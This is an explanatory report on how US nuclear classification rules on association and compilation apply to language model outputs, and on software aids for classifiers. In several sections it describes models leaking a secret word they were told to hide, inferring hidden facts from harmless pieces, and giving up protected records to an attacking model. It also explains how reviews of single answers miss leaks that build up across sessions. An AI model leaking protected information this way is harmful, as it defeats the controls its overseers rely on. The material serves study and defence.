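Under section 1045.130(c) of the eCFR, association applies to two or more unclassified facts that "when combined in a specific way result in a classified statement". It also applies if some or all of the facts are already classified and the combination needs a higher level or a more restrictive category. A derivative classifier may classify or upgrade a document because of an association. If the document has portion marks, each portion of the associated information takes the level and category of the association.

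Suppose the guide for the Lantern, the invented device from the earlier sections, classifies the name of the Lantern's shutter oil as Secret RD. A report says on page 2 that a company called Marlow supplies the oil, and on page 9 that Marlow makes only one product, an oil called M7. Either sentence would be unclassified without the other, but anyone who reads both knows that the Lantern uses M7. If the report has portion marks, both sentences are marked Secret RD.

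Compilation involves "a large number of often similar" pieces of information whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to merit classification, or classification at a higher level. Classifying by compilation requires a guide topic or a decision by the Director, as with the table of springs and oils from the simulation run. Matter classified as RD by compilation is never portion marked.

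The name of any one of the Lantern's 60 suppliers is unclassified, but a topic in a classification guide makes the full list Secret RD, because the list would show an adversary everything needed to build the device.

One way to tell the two apart is to try to write the secret down. A classifier can compare the sentence "The Lantern uses M7" with a guide topic. The supplier list has no such sentence, only a judgment that the whole list is worth more than its parts. That may be why the regulation leaves the judgment to the Director or to a topic the Director has approved. It may also explain the ban on portion marking. If every line had its own "U", people might copy the lines out one by one and think they were following the rules.

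### Why a conversation is harder than a report

An engineer asks a laboratory's language model on Monday who supplies the shutter oil, and the model answers Marlow. On Thursday, in a new session, the engineer asks what Marlow makes, and the model answers M7. A classifier who reviewed the two answers separately would correctly find both unclassified. The same thing could happen if two engineers asked one question each and shared the answers.

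The user can also supply part of the combination. If the engineer mentions in the question that Marlow supplies the Lantern's oil, the model's reply may contain only the fact that Marlow makes M7. A reviewer who reads only the model's outputs would see a harmless fact about an oil company.

Part 1045 does not define what counts as one piece of matter in a conversation. The compilation rule refers to pieces of information "in matter", so it presumably applies only when a single document or file, such as a saved session, contains them all. Answers to different people on different days may appear together only in the system's log. A classifier could therefore find every answer unclassified and still have to mark the log Secret RD.

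A reviewer also has no obvious point at which to stop a compilation that builds up over a conversation. An author submits a finished list, but a model may name one supplier today and two more next week, and no particular answer makes the collection classified. If no guide topic covers the collection, the Director has up to 90 days to decide whether it is classified, and the user could have the rest of the list by then.

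The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the text. For n statements, the number of pairs is:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A report with 20 statements has 190 pairs. A user's history with 2,000 statements has 1,999,000 pairs and more than 1.3 billion combinations of three. Classifiers don't check pairs one at a time, because someone who knows that the oil is secret will be alert to any mention of a supplier. But this depends on the same person reading the whole history and remembering what the model wrote months earlier.

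### What should a reviewer judge?

A laboratory has to choose how much text a reviewer considers at once. Each larger unit catches some combinations that the smaller ones miss:

| Unit of review | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | A direct statement that the Lantern uses M7 | Two facts in neighboring sentences |
| Answer | Both facts in one answer | One fact in the question, or in another answer |
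| Session | Facts spread over one conversation | A user who starts a new session |
| A user's whole history | Facts collected over weeks or months | Colleagues who pool their answers |
| Everyone's history | Facts collected by a group | Facts from outside the system |

The larger units take longer to review and produce more false alarms. If the laboratory judges everyone's history together, an engineer who asks about Marlow's products could receive an answer marked Secret RD because someone in another building once asked who supplied the oil. After a few years, almost any new fact might complete a classified combination. The reviewer would also need access to every program the users discussed.

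Reviewing even the largest unit doesn't account for what readers already know. If Marlow's public website lists only one oil, the supplier's name is enough to reveal the secret. In that case, it is better to change the guide so that the supplier's name is Secret RD. A reviewer can then find the problem in a single sentence, but every report that names the supplier also becomes classified.

Missing a combination of statements that is classified does little harm if the text stays on a classified system among people with the right access. The greater risk is that someone copies one answer a week into unclassified email, each harmless by itself. The most useful thing to review is probably everything that person has already moved off the system, which should be much less text than their full chat history.

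*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes between secrets that a reader can deduce from one response and those that emerge only from several. It finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against the second kind. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. It measures leakage by mutual information, roughly how much an output reduces a reader's uncertainty about a secret. Even if each step in a chain of AI agents stays under a set limit, the whole system can leak significantly more.

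As an extreme case, suppose the Lantern has a secret setting, a digit from 0 to 9. One answer gives a random digit, say 6. Another adds 6 to the setting and gives the last digit of the sum, which is 3. Each answer alone fits all ten settings equally well, so it reveals nothing about the setting. Together they show that the setting is 7.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether AI agents protect sensitive information better when they share records of their conversations. They split invented records among several agents, so that one might hold customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacking model then questioned the agents in turn. In 119 scenarios, two of the tested models refused 31–39% of sensitive requests when each agent reasoned alone. When the agents pooled their records of the conversation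 and any one of them could veto an answer, they refused 86–90%. They completed 66–70% of harmless tasks this way, compared with 64–76% when reasoning alone.

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so these figures approximate a worst case. They don't isolate the effect of a longer history, because the stronger defense also used a list of sensitive fragments and a vote. Another defense, in which each agent tried to guess what the questioner wanted, refused an even larger share of sensitive requests (89–97%) without pooling records, but it completed only 53–62% of the harmless tasks.

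### The Nth Country Experiment

How much a laboratory should worry about this depends on how easily people can assemble secrets from open sources. The Livermore weapons laboratory tested that in the Nth Country Experiment. In the spring of 1964, it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the project's declassified records.

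The physicists could use unclassified computing and technical support, but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated only in writing with the committee that monitored them, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They also received security clearances, because any weapon design information they produced would be born secret.

The project was planned for one year but took about three. The physicists produced a detailed design, and James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, told them it would have worked if built. Frank later explained to officials that two facts about the project were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. Any further detail was Secret RD.

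Using open sources clearly did not make the result unclassified. The Department of Energy has withheld the bibliography, although every publication in it was unclassified. The department doesn't cite compilation as the reason in the published records, but its reasoning is probably similar. A list of the publications that three successful designers found useful would save somebody else a lot of searching.

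The experiment is weaker evidence that harmless facts add up to a secret by themselves. The physicists spent years on calculations and design choices, so they created new information as well as combining old information. Nobody built the device, and the laboratory ran the experiment only once. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer than blueprints. Historians call the part that blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working with others.

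### The Progressive case

Fifteen years after the experiment began, a court considered a similar question about a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. It described how hydrogen bombs work, and Morland said the information came from public sources. In February 1979 an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

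According to the district judge's opinion in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the department's classification director and an assistant secretary found that a significant part of the article was Secret RD. They offered to help rewrite that material, but the magazine refused and the government sued. By suing, the government publicly confirmed that the article contained real secrets. The "no comment" rule normally exists to prevent such confirmation.

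The government argued that it could classify even public information if somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that would cause immediate and irreparable harm. It emphasized the danger of explaining certain concepts together for the first time. This argument closely resembles classification by association. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same data, and that the First Amendment protected publication.

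On March 26, Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and barred publication of the restricted parts. He accepted that public sources contained some of the information, but gave weight to the skill needed to recognize what was relevant and ask the right questions. He gave the example of a scientist who worked out a secret about the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

However, Warren also found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so the court never had to decide whether the government could suppress an article made up entirely of public facts. The two sides' experts disagreed about how much was already public, and that dispute was never resolved at trial.

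The order soon lost its purpose because the secret was published elsewhere. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry, says that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the secret. The department classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. The entry in the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) reads only "DISMISSED".

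As *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes, this is still the only case in which a court has directly considered "born secret" information. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Nobody can be sure that a court would let the government stop a company from publishing a chatbot's synthesis of public facts. However, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could now decide to classify such text.

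### What language models have inferred in experiments

Dobson and Selden needed years, and Morland had to know which questions to ask. Language models could greatly reduce the time and expertise this kind of work requires. Some experiments have measured how well the models do it, but none involved nuclear weapons data.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had all linked to their professional profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. By searching the web and combining clues such as employers and interests, the agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost $1–4.

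These people had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users. In a more realistic test with partly redacted interviews, the agent identified nine of 33 scientists, by the researchers' own judgment. Lermen and colleagues think that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, and that the main change is the cost. This matters for classification guides too, because a topic may be unclassified partly because combining it with other facts seemed like too much work for anyone to bother.

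Models can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements that gave the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement named the city or its country. Afterwards the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

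The method was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complex patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either. A model trained only on reviewed, unclassified reports could still learn a fact that is Secret RD, even if every report was marked correctly. A reviewer who checked the training data one document at a time would not find that fact.

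A text can even reveal a secret without containing any relevant facts. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model, given two options, could often identify it from the story's themes and imagery. It chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the instructions to hide the word were stronger, some models avoided the subject so carefully that the avoidance became a clue. Short jokes did not reveal the word, apparently because the models kept repeating the same few jokes.

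This kind of leak would also accumulate. If the choice based on each story were independently right 79% of the time, a majority vote over five stories would be right about 93% of the time. But choosing between two words is far easier than finding an unknown number, so the experiment does not show that a model's prose would reveal something like a shutter's closing time.

Deleting sensitive words often leaves enough context to infer them. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested eleven models on editing 514 texts, including government emails, under written security policies. It used a list of 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the originals. When the models only masked words, they removed 36–52% of the sensitive statements. Rewriting the texts removed up to 80.9%, but at that level only 37.6% of the harmless statements remained. The test may exaggerate the danger, because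 the model that checked the edited texts was given each statement, while a real reader would have to think of it first.

Some apparent inference is also just guessing. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented 16 companies with public records and wrote 128 questions about their private affairs. Six systems, including four language models, tried to answer. No system ever answered 56 of the questions correctly, and choosing the most common answer every time accounted for most of each system's score. Al Ameen therefore divides accuracy into two parts:

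accuracy = (share of answers the record supports × share of those read correctly) + lucky guesses

Suppose the public record supports 30% of the answers. If a model reads 80% of those correctly and correctly guesses another 20% of all the answers, its accuracy is 44%, and almost half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A laboratory that tested whether a model could infer secrets would also need to correct for guessing. Otherwise, it might classify harmless reports because a model had guessed a detail such as the number of blades in a shutter.

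### What is still conjecture

The two publications that deal most directly with government secrets offer less evidence. In *AI and Declassification*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Klein (2024) argues that foreign governments could train models on leaked and released American documents and use them to guess redacted text. The surrounding text would give context, and the size of a black box would show the length of the missing words. A model might also learn habits in how officials write about a secret program. Klein, a former chair of a federal board on privacy and civil liberties, expects that many guesses would be wrong but that analysts could discard them. The argument is plausible, but the article reports no experiment.

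Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), who work for a defense contractor, argue in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* that a model can come to need a higher classification level as it takes in more data and connects the pieces. They ran a test on 15 internal documents about a piece of software, nine of which mentioned the tool their company had used to build it. They removed about 70% of the references to the tool, trained a small model on the documents and asked it one question, about which tool the company had used. The model answered correctly.

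But the other 30% of the references still contained the answer, and the model could have learned it from them. The test therefore shows that incomplete redaction fails, but it doesn't show that a model can deduce a secret from harmless pieces. *Connecting the Dots* is better evidence for that claim, although the secret in its test was only the location of Paris.

Klein recommends that agencies test proposed releases by having models try to infer the redacted parts. A weapons laboratory could test its unclassified reports in a similar way. It would choose facts that its guides classify, confirm that no report states them, and see whether a model not trained on classified data can work them out from the reports. Any correct answers would probably be RD, and the list of reports that made them possible might be too.

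## Could software make the classification decision?

Software can read a document and suggest a classification, but the current rules do not let it make the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1045.115*, which covers who may classify, requires "specific authority and/or training" for derivative classification of Restricted Data and limits classifiers to their "subject areas of expertise". The Department of Energy's order allows only "individuals with appropriate authorities" to classify documents. Derivative classifiers cannot delegate their authority even to a trained colleague, so they presumably cannot delegate it to a program.

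The order allows exceptions. A field office manager can ask to meet a requirement in a different way, but has to explain why and describe the alternative measures. An exception to the order would not waive the regulation, however, so the department would probably have to amend Part 1045 before software could classify a document on its own.

Software can still help a classifier with much of the work. Here are some possible uses for the engineer's memo about the Lantern's shutter:

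| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Check the markings | Point out that the front page has no classification authority block |
| Flag a passage | Highlight "closed in four seconds" |
| Suggest a guide topic | Propose topic 3.3, which makes the closing time Secret RD |
| Rank documents for review | Put the memo ahead of a cafeteria menu |

Checking markings is the easiest of these tasks, and it would address the most common kind of human error. A presentation published by the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024) outlines a system for old records. The software would look for existing markings, including RD, and then for unmarked RD.

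A laboratory could also follow the letter of the rules while leaving the decision to software. If a classifier approved 500 suggestions an hour, a qualified person's name would appear on every document, but that person would have read very little. The order protects classifiers from penalties if they interpret the guidance reasonably, but that protection probably would not cover approving a suggestion without reading it.

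### Rules built from a guide

One way to automate part of the review is to translate guide topics into rules a computer can apply. Garcia, Lee and colleagues at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, demonstrated this in *Protecting Sensitive Textual Information Using Information Extraction and Semantic Technologies* (2018). They used public web pages about the James Webb Space Telescope as a harmless substitute for weapons data and pretended that some of the facts were secret.

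Under one of their rules, any text that mentioned an infrared detector together with a material was highly sensitive. The software had a map of the telescope's parts and their alternative names, so the rule also covered a sentence about "MIRI", one of the detectors. If a text gave enough details of the main mirror, such as its size and its 18 segments, the software could treat this as a mention of the mirror even if the text didn't name it. For each match, the user would see the passage and the reason for the concern.

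A similar rule for the Lantern might be "shutter + length of time = Secret RD". It would catch "closed in four seconds", but it would also flag "the shutter team met for an hour" and miss "the shutter closes about as fast as you can say its name". Garcia and colleagues accepted false alarms because a person would probably check the results. Missed passages are more serious than false alarms. Someone also has to keep the map of parts and names up to date.

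### What happens when classifiers see suggestions

Sandia later tested how software suggestions affect real derivative classifiers. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 14 participants received 24 paragraphs about a particular weapon system, 16 of which were classified. Half of the paragraphs came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

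Some suggestions imitated a model that had learned which terms distinguish classified documents from unclassified ones, and others imitated software that applied rules from the classification guide. Correct suggestions raised the classifiers' accuracy, and wrong ones lowered it. For security reasons, the researchers published only the changes in accuracy.

The classifiers' accuracy fell most, by 25% compared with no suggestion, when the term-based model labeled a classified paragraph "unclassified" and listed the terms behind its answer. Their accuracy did not drop significantly when the rule-based software wrongly labeled one "unclassified" without an explanation. The classifiers seem to have treated the list of terms as evidence for the wrong label.

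The second experiment was closer to normal work. Seven classifiers reviewed whole documents of up to 113 pages, with an interactive guide beside the text. When the rule-based software made a correct suggestion on a classified document, their accuracy doubled and they took 42% less time. Wrong suggestions had no clear effect, perhaps because the classifiers could check the guide. The group was too small for significance tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in accuracy ran from 43% to 157%.

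If suggestions doubled accuracy, classifiers working without them chose the exact level and category at most half the time. That is an error rate of at least 50%, far above the roughly 1% that inspectors found at the weapons laboratories. But the participants could not consult colleagues or set a difficult document aside, and Stites and colleagues warn that the results do not represent normal performance. The experiment still suggests that some documents are hard for a classifier working alone.

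The participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. People also tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes, but its users might catch a smaller share of them. A laboratory could ask classifiers to record their own decision before they see the tool's suggestion, but this would lose most of the time the tool saves.

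### Models trained on past decisions

Developers can train a model on documents that officials have already classified, instead of writing rules. Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, did this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with declassified US documents. Their best results came from DeBERTa, a language model better suited to sorting text than writing it. It identified over 70% of the Top Secret documents and had a macro F1 score of 0.75.

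F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 80% and a recall of 70% give an F1 of about 0.75. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each classification level, counting every level equally, so a model cannot get a high score just by doing well on the most common level. Older methods in the study had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of the Top Secret documents, which were a small minority.

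With a recall just above 70%, the model missed nearly three in ten Top Secret documents. Some of these misses may be fairly harmless, because labeling a Top Secret document "Secret" counts as a miss, just as labeling it "unclassified" does.

The labels may be wrong. They record what an official decided at the time, and another official might have decided differently. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), a study of leaked diplomatic cables, calls such labels "uniquely reliable" because trained officials assigned them, but Gelbard and Hamilton are more cautious. If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model would score only 95%, and a model that scored higher would be copying some of the officials' mistakes.

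Classification markings left in the training text cause a different problem. If "TOP SECRET" remains at the top of a page, a model can learn to classify the page by that marking instead of by its contents. It would then do well on test pages that also have markings and fail on new text, which has none yet.

In *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) used 14 search patterns to remove these clues before training their model, a modified version of DeBERTa. It had a macro F1 of 0.93 on 9,005 leaked cables and 0.91 on 24,706 historical diplomatic records. The best of three general language models they trained for the same task reached only 64% accuracy. But all three were small open models from 2024, so we can infer little from this result about the much larger models of 2026.

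The high scores probably would not carry over to weapons data. A cable's subject can be a good clue to its sensitivity, but the classification of a sentence about the Lantern's shutter may depend on whether it says "four seconds" or "under a minute". A model could learn that documents about shutters are often Secret and still be unable to tell the two versions apart. Old decisions also reflect old guides, so if the department declassifies a fact, every earlier document that mentions it becomes a misleading example.

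### Trials inside the government

According to the American Historical Association, the State Department began combining human review with machine learning in March 2023 to decide whether cables from 1998 could be released, the first such use in a US declassification program. Reviewers label a set of cables, and the model learns from the labels. It then gives each new cable a score between 0 and 1, according to State Department slides. A cable near 0 can probably be declassified, while one near 1 probably needs continued protection.

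A State Department official said in ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* that the department's declassification tool was 97% accurate in a pilot that involved staff throughout. Accuracy alone does not show how many secrets a tool would miss. If 3% of the cables needed protection, a program that released everything would also be 97% accurate.

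These cables are also less dangerous than weapons data. Federal News Network describes dozens from late 1997 that the department released, including a report on discord in the Bulgarian Socialist Party. The tool might embarrass a diplomat by releasing such a report too early.

A pilot at the health department gives a better idea of speed. Its software redacts names, addresses and trade secrets from records that the public has requested. According to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours. An Energy Department inspector at Los Alamos covered perhaps 330 pages a day, so the same job would have taken one inspector about 40 days. Health department analysts must approve each redaction the software suggests, and the error rate is below 5%. That may be acceptable for a first draft of a redaction, but it would be far too high where an error could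 release Restricted Data.

The Pentagon has a more ambitious plan. In October 2026 its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of Air Force AI tools. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the roll-out was under way.

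A reference that records officials' decisions is less radical than software that makes them. The Energy Department's guides already serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. It is unclear how far the Pentagon intends to go. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher whom Lawrence interviewed, thought automation could reduce misclassification but might also spread mistakes faster.

ACME does not seem to cover RD. According to the summary in IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force's request to companies refers to Executive Order 13526 and its implementing rules, which govern National Security Information, not RD.

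### Giving a model the guide

A language model can read the guide itself, which avoids some of the problems with learning from old decisions. As a next step, Gelbard and Hamilton suggest having the software look up the relevant guidance and give it to the model along with the document. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a similar method to stop programmers from sending sensitive company data to AI coding tools. A language model reads a written policy and the programmer's message, then returns a decision with the categories that apply. If the policy changes, the company can edit the file instead of training a new model.

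Navy officials discussed the same idea at a conference in 2024. David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization, said people expected a little assistant that would suggest a classification for each paragraph of an email. "It turns out, it's really hard," he said, according to Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*. Classification guides are general, so people have to work out how they apply to particular cases. The guides also tend to list what needs protection without explaining why. Broyles thought language models had not changed much yet but might be able to supply the missing reasons. When he asked Google's chatbot Bard what to protect about satellites, it listed orbital parameters and explained that someone could use them to track the satellite.

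Newer models have probably made part of the problem much easier. A current model should easily recognize that "about as fast as you can say its name" describes a length of time, which a simple rule would miss. It could also apply the reasons behind a topic if it had them. The Department of Energy records these reasons but does not show them to most classifiers, so a laboratory might be able to give a model better guidance than its staff receive.

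No one seems to have published a test of a current language model with a real nuclear classification guide. The closest published evidence comes from export control, where officials compare products with a long list of technical descriptions to decide which need a license. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the research institute IAPS, tested Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, on example products and gave it a tool for searching the federal regulations. The model sometimes relied on hints in the question, such as a product description that used exactly the same measurements as the regulation. IAPS recommends further tests with realistic descriptions that include plenty of irrelevant detail.

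Real simulation results would be even harder to classify. For the curve with 40 ripples from the Lantern simulation, a model would have to attribute the ripples to the motor and use the fact that the motor pulses ten times a second. A strong model could easily do the arithmetic, but it might not count the ripples in the first place.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to build the best-known AI tool for checking nuclear text. The tool sorts conversations into worrying and benign ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. It is called a classifier because in machine learning that word means a program that sorts things into categories, but it doesn't decide whether information is classified.

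NNSA staff spent a year testing whether Claude could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic explains that NNSA then gave it a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, because it did not want to share its users' data. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked whether the results were correct.

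The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labeled the rest as benign, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It did not flag any harmless prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since the misses are 5.2% of the harmful prompts but 3.8% of all prompts. The test used just over 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. Finding no false alarms among those 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to almost 4%.

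Anthropic then used the classifier on a share of real conversations, and it produced some false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

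A worrying conversation need not contain RD, and one that contains RD need not be worrying:

| Conversation | Worrying? | Contains RD? |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a power reactor stays cool | No | No |
| A historian quotes the Lantern's number of blades from a leaked report | No | Yes |
| A stranger asks how to build a Lantern, and the chatbot refuses | Yes | No |
| A stranger asks how to build a Lantern, and the chatbot gives the closing time | Yes | Yes |

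Anthropic's classifier could separate the top two conversations from the bottom two very well and still be no use to a derivative classifier, because it detects signs of the user's intent, while a classification guide applies to the facts in the text.

A public tool that detected Restricted Data would also let anyone confirm secrets by submitting enough guesses. NNSA's list of general warning signs reveals much less.

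### What software would do better than people

Software could quickly compare a document with every topic in every guide. The Department of Energy's guides contain thousands of topics, more than anyone could remember. A classifier who works mainly on shutters might not notice that a sentence about oil matches a topic in a guide on suppliers, but a search program would.

A program with access to every guide would bring together information that the department deliberately keeps apart. The laboratory would have to run it on a system approved for the most sensitive guide, in line with the ISOO notice on AI systems. The program's suggestions could also reveal topics that a classifier has no need to know. A laboratory might therefore have to restrict the program to the guides each classifier may read, and would lose some of the benefit of giving it every guide.

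Software can also be more consistent than human classifiers. Two people may disagree about a vague sentence, while a program with fixed settings should give the same answer each time. But when a program is wrong, it repeats the error in every similar document. Programs can also be sensitive to small changes in the text. Sariçiçek and Dener describe an earlier experiment in which altered spelling cut one neural network's accuracy from about 99% to 55%, though a person could presumably have read the text with little difficulty.

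New facts are a harder problem because if no topic covers a fact, only the Director can decide whether it is RD. Software would hide such cases if it always picked the closest topic, so it needs a way to report that none fits. Language models might help to write new topics faster. A Pentagon solicitation seeks a system that can generate and review classification guides. Even if software drafted every topic, the Director would have to approve each one for RD.

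Software is probably most promising as a second check on text that a human reviewer has already found unclassified, and it could be useful there even if it missed more classified passages than the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of classified passages and the software misses 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1.5%. The actual rate would probably be higher, because both would tend to miss the same difficult passages.

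### When few outputs contain secrets

How much work software saves also depends on how common RD is in the text it checks. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 10,000 model outputs, 100 of which contain RD. The software has a recall of 70%, about the same as Gelbard and Hamilton's model had for Top Secret documents, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs.

The software finds 70 of the 100 outputs with RD and misses 30. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless outputs, or 495. Its precision is therefore:

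precision = 70 ÷ (70 + 495) = 12%

Raising the recall to 99% has a large effect on the number of missed secrets but little effect on precision:

| | 70% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with RD that the software finds | 70 | 99 |
| Outputs with RD that it misses | 30 | 1 |
| Harmless outputs that it flags | 495 | 495 |
| Precision | 12% | 17% |

Most of the flags are still false alarms because harmless outputs are much more common. To improve precision, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate. If they cut it from 5% to 0.5%, the software would flag only about 50 harmless outputs, and precision would rise to 66%.

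In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues trained models that could find 90% of classified diplomatic cables with a false-alarm rate of just under 11%. At the same rates, 10,000 outputs containing 100 secrets would produce nearly 1,100 false alarms, and about 8% of the flagged outputs would be secret.

Low precision is tolerable. If a person needs five minutes per output, checking the 594 flagged by the better software would take about 50 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. The danger is in the unflagged outputs, which nobody checks. They include 30 secrets at 70% recall and one at 99%, and even one may be too many if the laboratory plans to release the outputs to the public.

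A model trained on weapons data might produce RD much more often, since people would mainly use it to ask about weapons. If half of the 10,000 outputs contained RD, the precision of software with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would rise from 12% to 93%, but the software would miss 1,500 outputs with RD instead of 30. Even with 99% recall, it would miss 50.

The laboratory would also need to measure the software's recall. To be 95% confident that the software catches at least 99% of classified passages, the laboratory would have to test it on about 300 classified passages without a miss. For 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. The passages would have to resemble real outputs, and derivative classifiers would have to label them correctly. If the classifiers got 1% of the labels wrong, the laboratory could not use those labels to show that the software was right 99.9% of the time.

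## Who would review the outputs of a model trained on weapons data?

No US agency or laboratory seems to have said publicly that it has trained a language model on Restricted Data. But commercial models already run on classified networks at the weapons laboratories, and officials have described plans to train models on classified data. Such training matters for review because the model could then put a secret into any answer, even if the user gave it nothing to read. A commercial model that only reads classified files while it answers has learned no secrets beforehand, except any that leaked into its public training data.

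### Models on classified networks

The laboratories started with unclassified text. In May 2024, Sandia gave its staff a private copy of ChatGPT for questions that were sensitive but unclassified, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

A year later, OpenAI representatives and armed security staff brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers at all three weapons laboratories share. Staff use Venado for weapons research, so the network almost certainly holds RD. Neither account mentions training o3 on RD. Vox calls the results of old nuclear tests "training data" for AI, but that could refer to other kinds of model,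 such as those that predict how a material behaves.

Los Alamos also has a chatbot called Terrier, which searches more than two million documents on the lab's classified network. Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*, explains that Terrier responds with results from the documents instead of a general answer written by AI. But language models also summarize the documents and pick out keywords for an index, and each summary is new text about weapons that no user asked for.

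In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing service for Secret RD, built with Amazon Web Services. It will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not name any language model. At an Amazon event the same day, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the agency had to keep pace with industry's tools, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). If it keeps pace, the laboratories will replace their models often, and what classifiers learn about how one model behaves may not apply to the next.

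The Defense Department also uses commercial models on its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of this work from Anthropic's models to others, including ChatGPT and Grok. A classified system is not necessarily approved for RD, so using models on one doesn't show that they have access to any.

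### Plans to train on classified data

Fortune (2026) describes government systems that keep sensitive documents in a secure library, separate from the commercial model that looks them up. Training a model on those documents removes that separation.

Chandler, a prototype from Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, is the closest public example of a laboratory-trained model. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and shares only the weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for another round of training.

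*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes training that starts with open models from Meta and Nvidia. The training data include about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) from public scientific papers and an initial set of about 150 million tokens from Sandia's own files. The slides do not state whether any of the laboratories' data are classified.

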